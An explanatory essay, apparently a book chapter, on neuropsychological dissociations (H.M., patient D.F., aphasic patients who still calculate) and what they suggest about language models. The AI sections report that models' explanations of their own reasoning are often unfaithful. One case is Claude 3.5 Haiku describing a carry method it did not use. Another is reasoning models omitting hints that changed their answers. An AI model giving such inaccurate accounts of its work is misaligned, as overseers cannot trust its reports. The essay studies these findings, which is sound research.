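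Nosofsky and Zaki imitated amnesia by testing healthy people after a delay, and these people's results closely matched those of the patients. Their model also reproduced the pattern in the weather prediction task, where amnesic patients keep up with healthy people at first but fall behind later.

One objection is that some patients seem to have no usable memory of the examples at all. In the model this means $s = 1$, so every item looks equally familiar and performance should fall to 50 per cent on both tasks. Yet a profoundly amnesic man known as E.P. recognised items no better than chance and categorised them almost normally. In *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, Palmeri and Flanery falsely told healthy people that they had seen patterns too briefly to notice, then gave them the usual test. They also categorised better than chance, so people can learn the category from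 the test itself. This probably explains part of E.P.'s success, but perhaps not all success of this kind, because Andrea Bozoki and her colleagues reported in 2006 that patients with mild Alzheimer's disease did better on such a test if they had seen training examples first.

Another group of critics doubts that people learn the weather prediction task unconsciously. Ben Newell, David Lagnado and David Shanks argued in 2007 that healthy people know quite well which cards predict what, and that they learn less while also doing a memory task. *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008) found that amnesic patients, too, had good explicit knowledge of how the cards worked, which undermines one half of the double dissociation. Price casts doubt on the other half in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*. Healthy older adults were also impaired on the task, and performance seemed to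 depend on working memory and hypothesis testing. Parkinson's disease can affect both, so patients with Parkinson's may have failed for reasons unrelated to habit learning.

Christopher Berry, Shanks and their colleagues apply the one-memory idea to priming, the improvement in identifying something after a previous encounter with it. In their model, recognition and priming both depend on the strength of the same memory trace, but each measure has its own random noise, which is greater for priming. Suppose studying an item strengthens its trace by 1 unit in healthy people and 0.5 in patients. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for recognition and 4 for priming, the groups differ by 0.5 standard deviations on recognition but only 0.125 on priming. Researchers would need about sixteen times as many measurements to detect the priming difference, so the patients' priming would look intact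 in a small experiment.

The model therefore predicts that amnesia weakens priming rather than sparing it. Berry and his colleagues confirmed this in 2014 with fragmented pictures much like the ones H.M. saw. *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory* reports the same pattern in healthy old age, with a small loss of priming that individual studies rarely detect. *Explaining the association between repetition priming and source memory* (Lange and Berry, 2021) reports that priming is stronger for items whose original context people remember correctly. But we would also expect this correlation if two separate memory systems took in the same well-attended items.

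On balance, the one-memory theories have a strong case on priming and a reasonable one on weather prediction, but they explain much less about mirror drawing, where patients with almost no memory of the sessions learn at a normal rate and keep the skill. The separation between motor skill and memory for events is therefore the most secure part of the evidence, and it holds whether or not the brain has exactly two memory systems.

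### Skill and report in language models

Testing a skill should involve asking people to use it, because their own accounts can be wrong. An interviewer who only asked H.M. what he had learned would have missed his skill at mirror drawing. The Parkinson's patients remembered their session well, so an interviewer might have credited them with a skill they did not have. H.M. also misdescribed his method in a card-sorting test, where he had to work out from the examiner's feedback whether to sort by colour, form or number, and to switch whenever the rule changed. Milner and colleagues report that he did this very well, but afterwards he thought he had used the same principle throughout. The same point applies to vision in the patient D.F., who could use shapes she could not describe.

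Language models show similar gaps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a replacement network with units that are easier to interpret and traced how those units influenced one another. One pathway estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

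The explanation describes a correct way to add, but apparently not the one the model used. The model probably learned to add as training adjusted its connections, and learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. H.M., by contrast, made his mistake because he had forgotten what he did. Lindsey and his colleagues say that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

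*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, documents the opposite gap, in which the explanation is better than the performance. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they asked the model to recognise examples, produce new ones or edit text to fit the concept. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing, the average failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples (about 27 per cent wrong answers) and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

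Reciting a definition may simply be easier for a model than applying it, since definitions are common in training texts. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Even so, testers cannot assume that a model that gives a correct definition can also apply it. A correct definition is good evidence of understanding in a student because students who can give one can usually apply it.

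Models that write out their reasoning before answering may not give a full account either. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their own processing. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues reported one in 2025 that resembles the weather task. They trained models to choose between options, such as flats or holidays, using a randomly chosen weight for each attribute, which the training examples never stated. The weights the models later reported correlated at about 0.5 with those they used, and training on such reports made them more accurate. In a more direct test reported the same year, Lindsey inserted the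 internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was working and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials with the most effective settings, and almost never reported one when he had inserted nothing. Repetition of human texts does not easily explain these correct reports, but the success rate is far too low to rely on what a model says about itself.

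### Do AI systems have amnesia?

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities and gives GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. It says that systems that cannot keep learning suffer from "amnesia". Comparing these systems with H.M. shows where that word is accurate.

The comparison with H.M. fits best for memory of events. A standard language model's connections are fixed once training ends, so a conversation leaves no trace in them. Knowledge from before the training cut-off stays available, much as H.M. kept his childhood memories. But within a conversation, the model can use details from hundreds of pages earlier, whereas H.M. forgot a three-digit number when someone changed the subject.

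The model retains new skills less well than H.M. did. He began the second day of mirror drawing with part of the first day's improvement, and amnesic patients can learn quite complex procedures. Glisky and Schacter (1988), in *Long-Term Retention of Computer Learning by Patients with Memory Disorders*, taught several of them to operate a computer. A model can also improve at a new task during a conversation if the user supplies examples, but with fixed connections it starts the next conversation no better at the task than it started the last. "Amnesia" therefore understates the model's deficit, since H.M. kept some of the skill he had gained from lessons he couldn't remember.

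One common remedy, used in many AI products, is to save notes and retrieve them later, much as an amnesic person might keep a diary. Hendrycks and his colleagues treat this as a workaround rather than a memory. A note can preserve a fact or an instruction, but H.M. could not have learned mirror drawing by reading about it. Another common remedy is to train a model further on records of its work, which changes its connections. This is closer to what H.M. kept, because the model may get better at a task without being able to recall practising it.

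A tester could tell these cases apart by copying Milner's design. The system would practise an unfamiliar task, begin a new session without its notes and try again. Fewer errors at the start of the new session than in its first attempts would show that it had kept some of the skill, whether or not it could report having seen the task before.

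## Patient D.F.: using shapes she could not describe

Someone who can pick up a small block neatly can normally also say roughly how wide it is. Both tasks seem to depend on seeing the block's shape. After a brain injury, a woman whom researchers call D.F. could pick up a block neatly but could not say roughly how wide it was.

*The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes how carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed D.F. in the shower in 1988, a few days after her 34th birthday. Her partner found her in time, but lack of oxygen had damaged her brain. When she came out of her coma, she could not recognise common objects or even her friends by sight. She improved a little, but was left with severe visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape. She could not tell a triangle from a circle. Her vision was still sharp,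 and she could recognise some objects by colour or texture, and others by touch.

The people around D.F. noticed that she handled objects surprisingly well. She could not report the orientation of a pencil an examiner held in front of her, but when she reached for it, she turned her hand correctly and grasped it.

### Posting a card and grasping a block

David Milner, a psychologist at Durham (not the Brenda Milner who tested H.M.), describes the first formal tests in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (2017). He and his colleagues turned a large slot in an upright disc to various angles. D.F.'s reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one, even when she could answer by turning a card in her hand. Yet she posted the card through the slot without difficulty, and her hand began to rotate the right way as soon as it started moving. Trouble finding words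 does not explain the difference, since she could respond by turning a card in both tasks.

Another test used blocks designed by the psychologist Robert Efron. They have the same colour, weight and surface area but different proportions, so one might be 5 centimetres square and another 10 centimetres by 2.5. D.F. could still judge the overall size of things, but the equal areas meant she could not use size to tell the blocks apart. She could not tell a square block from an oblong one, and when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, her estimates were unrelated to the actual width. But when she reached to pick a block up, her hand opened wider for wider blocks. People open their hand furthest about three quarters of the way to an object, so the opening reflects what they have seen rather than felt.

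Whitwell, Milner and colleagues measured both responses in *DF's Visual Brain in Action* (2014) and compared D.F. with 24 healthy women. For each extra millimetre of block width, D.F.'s grip opened 0.38 millimetres further, compared with an average of 0.65 for the healthy women. Her estimate grew by only 0.06 millimetres, compared with their average of 0.95. She was about 1.7 standard deviations below the healthy average at grasping and 6.8 below it at estimating.

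This adjustment of the hand to an object's width, called grip scaling, disappeared after a short delay. In a 1994 experiment, D.F. looked at a block, the experimenter took it away, and two seconds later she had to reach out as if it were still there. Her grip was no longer related to the block's width, although healthy people's grip still is after thirty seconds. Poor memory does not explain this, because D.F. opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, and with her eyes closed she could show a length of 5 centimetres as accurately as anyone else. The researchers concluded that she could not remember the block's width because she had never perceived it.

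D.F. could perform some actions after a delay. In Hesse and Schenk's *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream* (2014), she posted a letter after a delay as accurately as healthy people did, as long as neither she nor they could see the surroundings in the meantime. She did worse than they did when the surroundings and the moving hand were visible, apparently because she could not make good use of these cues.

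### Two visual streams and the reverse case

In 1992, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed an explanation in which visual information leaves the first visual areas, at the back of the brain, in two streams. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe and produces the conscious perception of objects, which people can remember and describe. The dorsal stream runs higher up, to the back of the parietal lobe, and guides movements from moment to moment. An older theory, based mostly on studies of monkeys, also described two streams, but in that theory one identified objects and the other located them. Goodale and Milner instead divided the streams by how the brain uses the information.

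D.F. had lost the ventral area that analyses shape, on both sides of her brain. According to the hypothesis, her dorsal stream could still work out the width of a block, but she could use the result only to guide her hand.

On its own, D.F.'s case is a single dissociation. The reverse case is optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the dorsal stream and makes people reach inaccurately for objects they can see and describe. The closest comparison is with a patient called R.V., because researchers tested both women with the same flat, pebble-like objects. These objects slip unless the finger and thumb press on suitable points on opposite sides. D.F. chose stable points but was at chance in saying whether two objects had the same shape. R.V. told the shapes apart easily but placed her fingers badly, so the objects often slipped from her grasp. Each woman did better than the other on one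 of the tasks, as Shallice's check for a double dissociation requires.

Experiments on healthy people support the same division. Milner reports that using magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt a dorsal area that controls grasping disturbed both immediate and delayed grasps, while disrupting the ventral shape area disturbed only delayed ones.

D.F.'s spared ability was limited. When she posted a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded on about half the trials, and on the others she was almost always wrong by about 90 degrees. She did not turn her wrist to match the angle of a cross, and she could not space her fingers to fit the holes in a transparent disc. Milner suggests that the dorsal stream alone can follow only one main axis at a time and that more complex shapes require help from the ventral stream.

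### Damage in the dorsal stream

The hypothesis attributes D.F.'s grasping to a healthy dorsal stream, but carbon monoxide rarely damages just one part of the brain. Later scans showed damage to the parieto-occipital cortex, part of the dorsal stream, on both sides, and thinning of the surrounding tissue.

This damage affects her pointing. In *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014) asked D.F. and nine healthy women to point to where a red dot had appeared on a screen. When D.F. could look at the dot, she was about as accurate as the others, except when she used her right hand for the furthest dots on the right, where part of her visual field is missing. When she had to keep her eyes on a central cross, she made large errors with both hands and on both sides. People with optic ataxia on both sides show the same pattern.

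Rossit, Harvey and colleagues, in *Impaired peripheral reaching and on-line corrections in patient DF*, found further signs of optic ataxia in D.F. Her errors grew with the target's distance from the point she was looking at, and her finger landed too close to that point. She was also poor at correcting a reach when the target moved. They concluded that D.F. is no longer a suitable single case for testing whether perception and action depend on different parts of the brain. They also repeated a criticism of the evidence from patients with optic ataxia, the other half of the double dissociation. These patients mostly misreach for things at the edge of their vision, but researchers had mainly tested their perception at the centre. Tests at the edge revealed perceptual problems too.

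Goodale and Milner's side replies that D.F.'s dorsal-stream damage lies outside the part needed for grasping. The damage is in the parieto-occipital cortex, which helps to guide reaches towards things seen from the corner of the eye, and this explains her poor pointing. The anterior intraparietal sulcus, which lies further forward, controls the shaping of the hand, and brain scans show strong activity there when D.F. grasps an object. Ganel and Goodale (2019), in *Still holding after all these years*, argue on these grounds that the double dissociation between D.F. and patients with optic ataxia still stands.

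The reply is reasonable for grasping at the centre of vision, but accepting it means giving up the simpler claim that D.F.'s dorsal stream was intact. Rossit and colleagues also point out that the activity was mainly in the right half of her brain, whereas healthy people who grasp with the right hand mostly use the left. Her brain may therefore have reorganised after the injury, which would make her grasping a less reliable guide to how other people grasp.

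Her performance at the centre of vision was not quite normal either. Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath (2012), in *20 years later*, compared D.F.'s original results with those of 20 new healthy participants on the same tasks. Her grip scaling for rectangular blocks was within the normal range, but she chose worse grasp points on the pebble-like objects, and her card posting was slightly but significantly less accurate. In each case, her deficit was much larger on the corresponding perceptual task, and the gap was far bigger than in healthy people. D.F. therefore has a strong dissociation rather than a classical one. This weakens the case that the system guiding her actions was completely spared, but hardly affects the finding that perception and action can be impaired to different degrees.

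### Touching an object that is not there

Thomas Schenk suspected that D.F.'s skill depended on touch. She felt an object's edges whenever she grasped it, but not when she only estimated its width. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), he used a mirror to separate what she saw from what she touched. D.F. looked at the reflection of a cylinder and reached behind the mirror. If an identical cylinder stood where the reflected one seemed to be, she adjusted her grip to its width. If there was nothing to grasp, she no longer did so. Schenk concluded that she used touch to make up for her poor perception of size.

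Goodale, Milner and their colleagues answered that reaching for an absent object is pantomime. People have to act out the grasp from what they consciously perceive, and D.F. did not perceive the width. Healthy people's behaviour fits this explanation. With nothing behind the mirror, their grip widened more steeply with the cylinder's width than in real grasping, much as it does when they estimate width.

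To test the idea, Whitwell and colleagues used a similar mirror but always kept a cylinder 4.8 centimetres wide behind it, regardless of the size of the reflected cylinder. Touch now gave D.F. no information about the width of the cylinder she saw. Her grip still opened 0.22 millimetres further for each extra millimetre of that width, which was not significantly less than the average of 0.40 for healthy people. In another test, she picked up each Efron block just after estimating its width, and her estimates were no better than before.

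The cylinders were a poor choice, though, because a wider cylinder is also a bigger object, and D.F. could see differences in size. Her estimates of the cylinders' widths grew by 0.65 millimetres for each extra millimetre of actual width, compared with almost nothing for the blocks. Her grip behind the mirror may therefore have followed overall size rather than shape.

In *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by returning to a 1994 experiment with Efron blocks. D.F. had looked at a block and pretended to grasp an imaginary copy of it 7.5 centimetres to the side, so her fingers touched only the table. Her grip scaling was normal compared with that of eight new healthy participants. She had grasped the real blocks earlier in the session, and touch may have helped to calibrate her hand. But her hand still needed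 information about which block was there, and only vision could provide it. Touch seems to matter mainly as a sign that the hand has reached something solid.

### Separate streams that work together

Schenk had earlier described D.F.'s loss differently. In *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F* (2006), he reported that she also did well on perceptual tasks if they concerned positions relative to her hand. For example, she could judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but not which was nearer to a cross. This suggests that what she can do depends on how the brain represents space as well as on whether the task is to see or to act. Goodale and Milner's hypothesis already assigns positions relative to the body to the dorsal stream and relations between objects to the ventral stream, so the two descriptions overlap. But her success on a purely perceptual task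 fits poorly with the summary that she lost perception and kept action.

It is also uncertain how separate the streams are in healthy people. In *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception* (2014), Christiansen, Christensen and colleagues showed participants a dim bar for 47 milliseconds. The participants touched its two ends with finger and thumb, then typed its length and angle. The touches and typed answers agreed more often than chance would predict, which the researchers took as evidence that both came from one representation. However, a faint, brief image probably causes errors in the first visual areas, before the streams divide, and these errors would affect both responses in the same way.

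In the most recent general reassessment, *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* (2024), MacNeil and Enns agree that Schenk's condition without touch was in effect a pantomime task. They also describe a shift towards treating the streams as interdependent. Some findings suggest that the dorsal stream contributes to the conscious perception of three-dimensional shape, and others that the ventral stream helps people judge an object's weight before they lift it. Milner and Goodale now accept that everyday behaviour requires both streams to work together. Two systems that cooperate in healthy people can still fail separately, so D.F.'s dissociation remains good evidence that using a shape and reporting it depend on partly different processes.

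### Clinical vision tests for AI models

Doctors use sets of short tests to find out which visual abilities a patient has lost. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave such tests to AI models that answer questions about images. Their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Of the 51 tests, 29 came from clinical sets and 22 from experimental psychology. The human scores used for comparison came from published norms or from a new online experiment with 60 people.

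Clinicians usually count a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a significant deficit. On the 50 tests where the researchers could apply this rule, GPT-4o and Claude each had 18 deficits and Gemini had 16. If scores follow the bell curve, a healthy person would have about one. The models did badly at comparing the lengths of lines, matching unfamiliar blobs and judging whether the gaps in two circles were in the same place, but they named objects from outlines or silhouettes at least as well as people did. Some of the deficits are uncertain because one clinical set has only five images per test, so a single mistake lowers the score by 20 percentage points.

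The three models had very similar strengths and weaknesses. The rank correlations between their scores, which compare the order of the tests from worst to best, were all above 0.79. The models are therefore more like copies of one case than three independent patients, which suggests a shared cause.

Storrs suggests that the cause is the training data. Captions on the internet often name the objects in a picture but seldom describe the exact length, angle or position of a line, so a model trained on captioned images gets a lot of practice at naming and little at measuring. People learn to see while moving around, and they need no special training to compare two lines.

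The format of the tests may also have contributed. In most of the object recognition tests, the model had to name something, whereas in many of the simpler visual tests it had to compare two or three images. Comparing images may be difficult for these models whatever the images contain. Format cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models named ordinary letters and shapes about as well as people did but were much less accurate at naming the same letters and shapes when they overlapped.

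Storrs says that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, which typically causes difficulty with simple shapes and patterns. But the condition usually also prevents people from recognising objects. D.F., for example, could not identify objects by their shape, whereas the models could name a silhouette, which has no colour or texture to help. A few patients do recognise real objects but cannot identify geometric shapes or separate overlapping ones, a pattern Storrs calls "incredibly rare". The deficits also differ in origin, since D.F. lost an ability that the models probably never acquired.

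The models may resemble D.F. more closely in one respect than their scores suggest. Huang and colleagues argued in 2025, from work on openly available models, that the part of a model that processes the image often captures relations such as length and angle well enough, but the part that writes the answer cannot use them without further training. D.F.'s brain likewise processed widths that she could not report. She could show this by reaching for a block, but a model that can only write answers has no other way to show what it has captured, so a tester has to examine its internal processing or train it further.

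Newer systems have also done poorly on basic visual tasks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports results from BabyVision, a test of simple visual skills. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro scored 18.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 9.8 per cent. Nano Banana Pro reached 35.4 per cent at finding differences between pictures, but every generator failed completely at mazes and connecting lines. These generators date from late 2025 and are a different kind of system from the models that Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

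Anyone repeating the clinical tests on current models will also have to decide which tools to allow. A model that can run its own code could measure two lines by counting pixels and answer correctly without being any better at comparing them by sight.

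## People with severe aphasia who can still calculate and reason

We tend to judge how well people think by how well they speak. This usually works because verbal ability and reasoning are correlated in healthy adults, but it can lead us to badly misjudge someone with aphasia. People with severe aphasia can hardly report anything, so researchers have to test their reasoning with as few words as possible.

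### Three men who lost grammar and kept arithmetic

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had large injuries in the left half of the brain. None of them could build a sentence. Out of sixty pictures, P.R. could name one aloud and the other two could name none.

In the main language test, the men heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of a dead lion and one of a dead man. Such sentences are reversible, because either noun could be the killer and only the grammar shows which one is. The researchers also gave the men sums that were reversible in a similar way, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, which use the same numbers but have different answers. Other sums depended on brackets. Anyone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets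 24 instead of 6.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible sentences, spoken (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Reversible sentences, written (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Reversible subtractions (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Only seven of the men's 52 mistakes on the bracketed sums came from working left to right, so they nearly always followed the brackets. They could also produce new numbers by rule. In one task they had to write a number between two whole numbers, then keep increasing it without reaching the larger one. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, switched to raising the last digit, and then went back to adding nines.

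A difference in difficulty cannot explain this single dissociation, because these men failed at the easier task. Healthy people understand "The man killed the lion" years before they can subtract 59 from 13.

All three men kept some language, however, and could still match most single words to pictures. S.O. also correctly judged whether 35 of 40 written sentences were grammatical, and his score of 32 on the spoken sentences was so low that guessing would produce it less than once in a thousand attempts. He was probably reversing some sentences systematically, which requires some sensitivity to their structure. His arithmetic was not intact either. He had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, yet he got only 13 of 20 ordinary multiplications and 11 of 20 ordinary divisions right. Varley and her colleagues give no scores from healthy people, so we cannot tell which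 of these results would count as deficits, but the gap between grammar and subtraction is still far too large to dismiss.

S.A. and S.O. were unreliable with number words but very good with digits, so Varley and colleagues think the men were not calculating silently in words. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46 per cent of the time. But he matched written number words to the right digits 96 per cent of the time, so he had not lost number words altogether.

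Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with severe loss of grammar could still reason about causes and about what other people believe. In a typical test of belief, one person leaves the room, another moves a toy, and the patient must work out where the first person will look for it. Reports on two more patients gave similar results. These tests concerned what one person thinks, not the harder question of what one person thinks another thinks.

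*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) lists other abilities that some people with severe aphasia keep, including planning, formal logic and finding their way around. It also describes brain imaging evidence that a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences but stays largely inactive when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some earlier imaging studies found activity in language areas during calculation. However, all three men could still calculate despite extensive damage to those areas, which suggests that calculation does not depend on much of that activity.

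### When language and reasoning decline together

Language and calculation separate less clearly in larger groups of patients. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that after a stroke, people with more severe aphasia tend to be worse at exact calculation but not at estimating quantities. *Beyond language* reports that patients with one form of progressive aphasia have more trouble with calculation than with recognising or producing numbers.

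Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the systems for language and reasoning lie close together in the brain, so one injury often damages both. Coltheart explained the link between meaning and reading in semantic dementia the same way, and the explanation is equally hard to test here. The link between language and exact calculation would also appear if many people store part of their arithmetic as words. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with Broca's aphasia who was very poor at recalling arithmetic facts but excellent at deriving answers from other facts. But S.A. seems to have kept his stored facts. He completed the 2, 5 and 10 times tables in 115 seconds and the 13, 15 and 18 times tables in 508 seconds, with no mistakes in either set.

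A similar dispute concerns reasoning with patterns. In Raven's matrices, a standard non-verbal test, people choose the piece that completes a pattern. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that people with aphasia did especially badly on items that require relating several features, compared with items that only require continuing a visual pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that language supports reasoning in particular. But the relational items are probably harder, and a general decline would also lower scores most on the hardest items.

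Some patients can still do exact calculation after a severe loss of grammar, but results from groups of patients suggest that this ability is often lost too.

### Damage to the reasoning network

For a double dissociation, researchers also need evidence that reasoning can fail while language survives. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, looked for such evidence in 80 people with brain injuries. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge. The multiple-demand system is a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that becomes active during many different difficult tasks. Parts of it lie next to language areas, and the borders vary from person to person, so a scan does not directly show which network an injury has damaged.

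The researchers used scans of healthy people to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each network, then added up these probabilities across each patient's injury. For example, ten cubic centimetres of damage in a region where 30 per cent of people have language areas would count as three cubic centimetres of language damage. To estimate how much fluid intelligence each patient had lost, they compared the patient's scores on two sets of puzzles with those expected for someone of the same age and estimated IQ before the injury.

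Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to lose more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), while damage to the language network showed almost no correlation with that loss (r = 0.04). The pattern reversed for verbal fluency, which the researchers measured by asking patients to list as many words as possible beginning with F, A or S. Verbal fluency had a correlation of −0.28 with language damage and 0.17 with multiple-demand damage.

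The fluid intelligence result is fairly convincing, and it held up in separate analyses of frontal injuries and left-sided injuries. But a correlation of −0.30 means the measure of damage accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in loss. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it was unlikely to detect how severe language loss affects reasoning.

The fluency result is weaker. Before calculating those correlations, Woolgar and colleagues removed the part of each fluency score that fluid intelligence could predict. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate language, but it also removes much of the effect that multiple-demand damage could have had on fluency, so part of the reversal may come from the method.

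### Christopher and his languages

Group correlations do not identify individuals who reason badly but speak well. *The Signs of a Savant*, by Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, describes the best-known candidate, an Englishman named Christopher who was born in 1962. He can read, write, speak, understand and translate more than twenty languages, with varying fluency, but he cannot look after himself or play noughts and crosses. He is a savant, a person with one ability far above their general level, though savants rarely excel at language.

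Smith and Tsimpli asked Christopher to translate passages from sixteen languages without preparation (*Linguistic modularity?*, 1991). He was reasonably competent in French, German, Greek and Spanish, and less consistent in the others. He translated a Swedish sentence about a cat purring on a girl's lap as "The cat spins in her knee". The Swedish words can mean that, but a translator thinking about the scene would not choose those meanings. Smith and Tsimpli noted that Christopher sometimes seemed not to care whether what he said made sense.

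At 27, Christopher scored 98 on the verbal half of a standard intelligence test and 52 on the non-verbal half, a gap almost the same as the one between H.M.'s IQ and his memory quotient. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between his language and his reasoning, because many of the non-verbal tasks involve arranging objects or drawing, and he has poor spatial vision and severe apraxia, a difficulty in planning movements. On a test of copying meaningless gestures, where any score below 90 per cent counts as apraxic, he scored 29 per cent with his right hand and zero with his left.

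Raven's matrices may be a fairer test of Christopher's reasoning, since they require no drawing or building. At about 14, his score corresponded to an IQ of 75, while his verbal IQ was 89. If the two tests correlate at 0.5, about a third of healthy people would have a gap at least that large in either direction. His adult scores, 76 and 98, are further apart, but about one healthy person in seven would have a gap at least that large. His English vocabulary score of 121 stands out much more, though it measures knowledge of words rather than grammar.

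In *On language savants and the structure of the mind*, Bates (1997) doubted that Christopher had an exceptional gift for language as a whole. She thought he might simply have normal English and a severe visual and spatial disability. His talent for foreign languages was mostly for words and their endings, and he spent most of his waking hours on them. When Smith and Tsimpli taught him an invented language, Epun, he was worse than ordinary learners at its arbitrary rules of sentence structure.

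Smith and Tsimpli had also concluded from his case that language has no cognitive prerequisites, meaning that a child needs no particular level of general thinking to acquire it. Bates pointed out that children learn most of their grammar between about eighteen months and three years, so grammar cannot require more than a toddler's thinking ability. Even Christopher's worst test results corresponded to a mental age of at least five. To prove Smith and Tsimpli's claim, researchers would need someone who learned grammar without even a two-year-old's thinking ability.

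The same argument applies to the genetic conditions that Fedorenko and colleagues cite. They describe language as close to typical in people with Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, which both cause intellectual disability. Bates, however, wrote 27 years earlier that language in Down syndrome is usually at or below mental age, and that most older children with Williams syndrome perform close to their mental age. Part of the disagreement may come from using different standards, since someone can have a basic command of grammar and still score well below others of the same age.

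In a debate about IQ, a Times Higher Education article on Smith and Tsimpli's work presented Christopher as a problem for the assumption that abilities cluster. John Radford, an emeritus professor, replied that someone with one very strong little finger does not disprove all-round athletic ability. He was right, because one exceptional person barely affects the general factor.

The evidence for this double dissociation is much clearer for grammar failing while arithmetic survives than for reasoning failing while language survives. The evidence for the latter includes modest correlations, disputed descriptions of genetic conditions and a man whose low scores partly reflect problems with his hands and eyes. Reasoning can probably still fail while language survives, because Fedorenko and her colleagues also cite many people with brain injuries who reason poorly but speak normally.

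### Is language mainly for communication?

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any kind of thought tested so far, and that its main function is communication. Besides the dissociation between language and thought, they cite signs that languages are efficient codes. Common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to stand close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between directly related words add up to 13. Japanese word order would give 15, and two mixed orders that few languages use would give 20 and 22.

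This is good evidence that communication has shaped language, but language could still be useful for thinking. The argument that thought does not need language therefore depends mainly on evidence from the patients and the brain scans.

One objection is that S.A., S.O. and P.R. had used language for decades before they fell ill and, as The Psychologist noted in its report on the study, may have needed it to learn arithmetic. Varley and her colleagues accept this possibility. It is also consistent with the mutualism model, in which one ability can help another develop and then become unnecessary.

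Fedorenko and her colleagues reply by pointing to deaf children whose parents do not sign, some of whom spend years with almost no language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relations. They also show delays in some kinds of reasoning, so language may make such thinking easier to acquire even though it is not necessary.

Small losses are harder to rule out. Most of the tests have only a few dozen items, and a score of 37 out of 40 on subtraction would not show whether a patient had become slower or could no longer follow a long proof. S.O.'s trouble with division suggests that someone who "can still calculate" may have declined considerably.

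Other critics question what counts as language. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, so he still has to explain how people with so little language reason as well as they do. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that the patients are evidence for an inner code, distinct from English or any other spoken language, in which all thinking takes place. Their abilities are compatible with such a code, but also with thought that has no language-like structure.

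### Fluent language models

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) uses the evidence from the brain to interpret AI. It distinguishes formal linguistic competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. Users easily assume that a fluent chatbot has both kinds of competence, because the people they know usually do.

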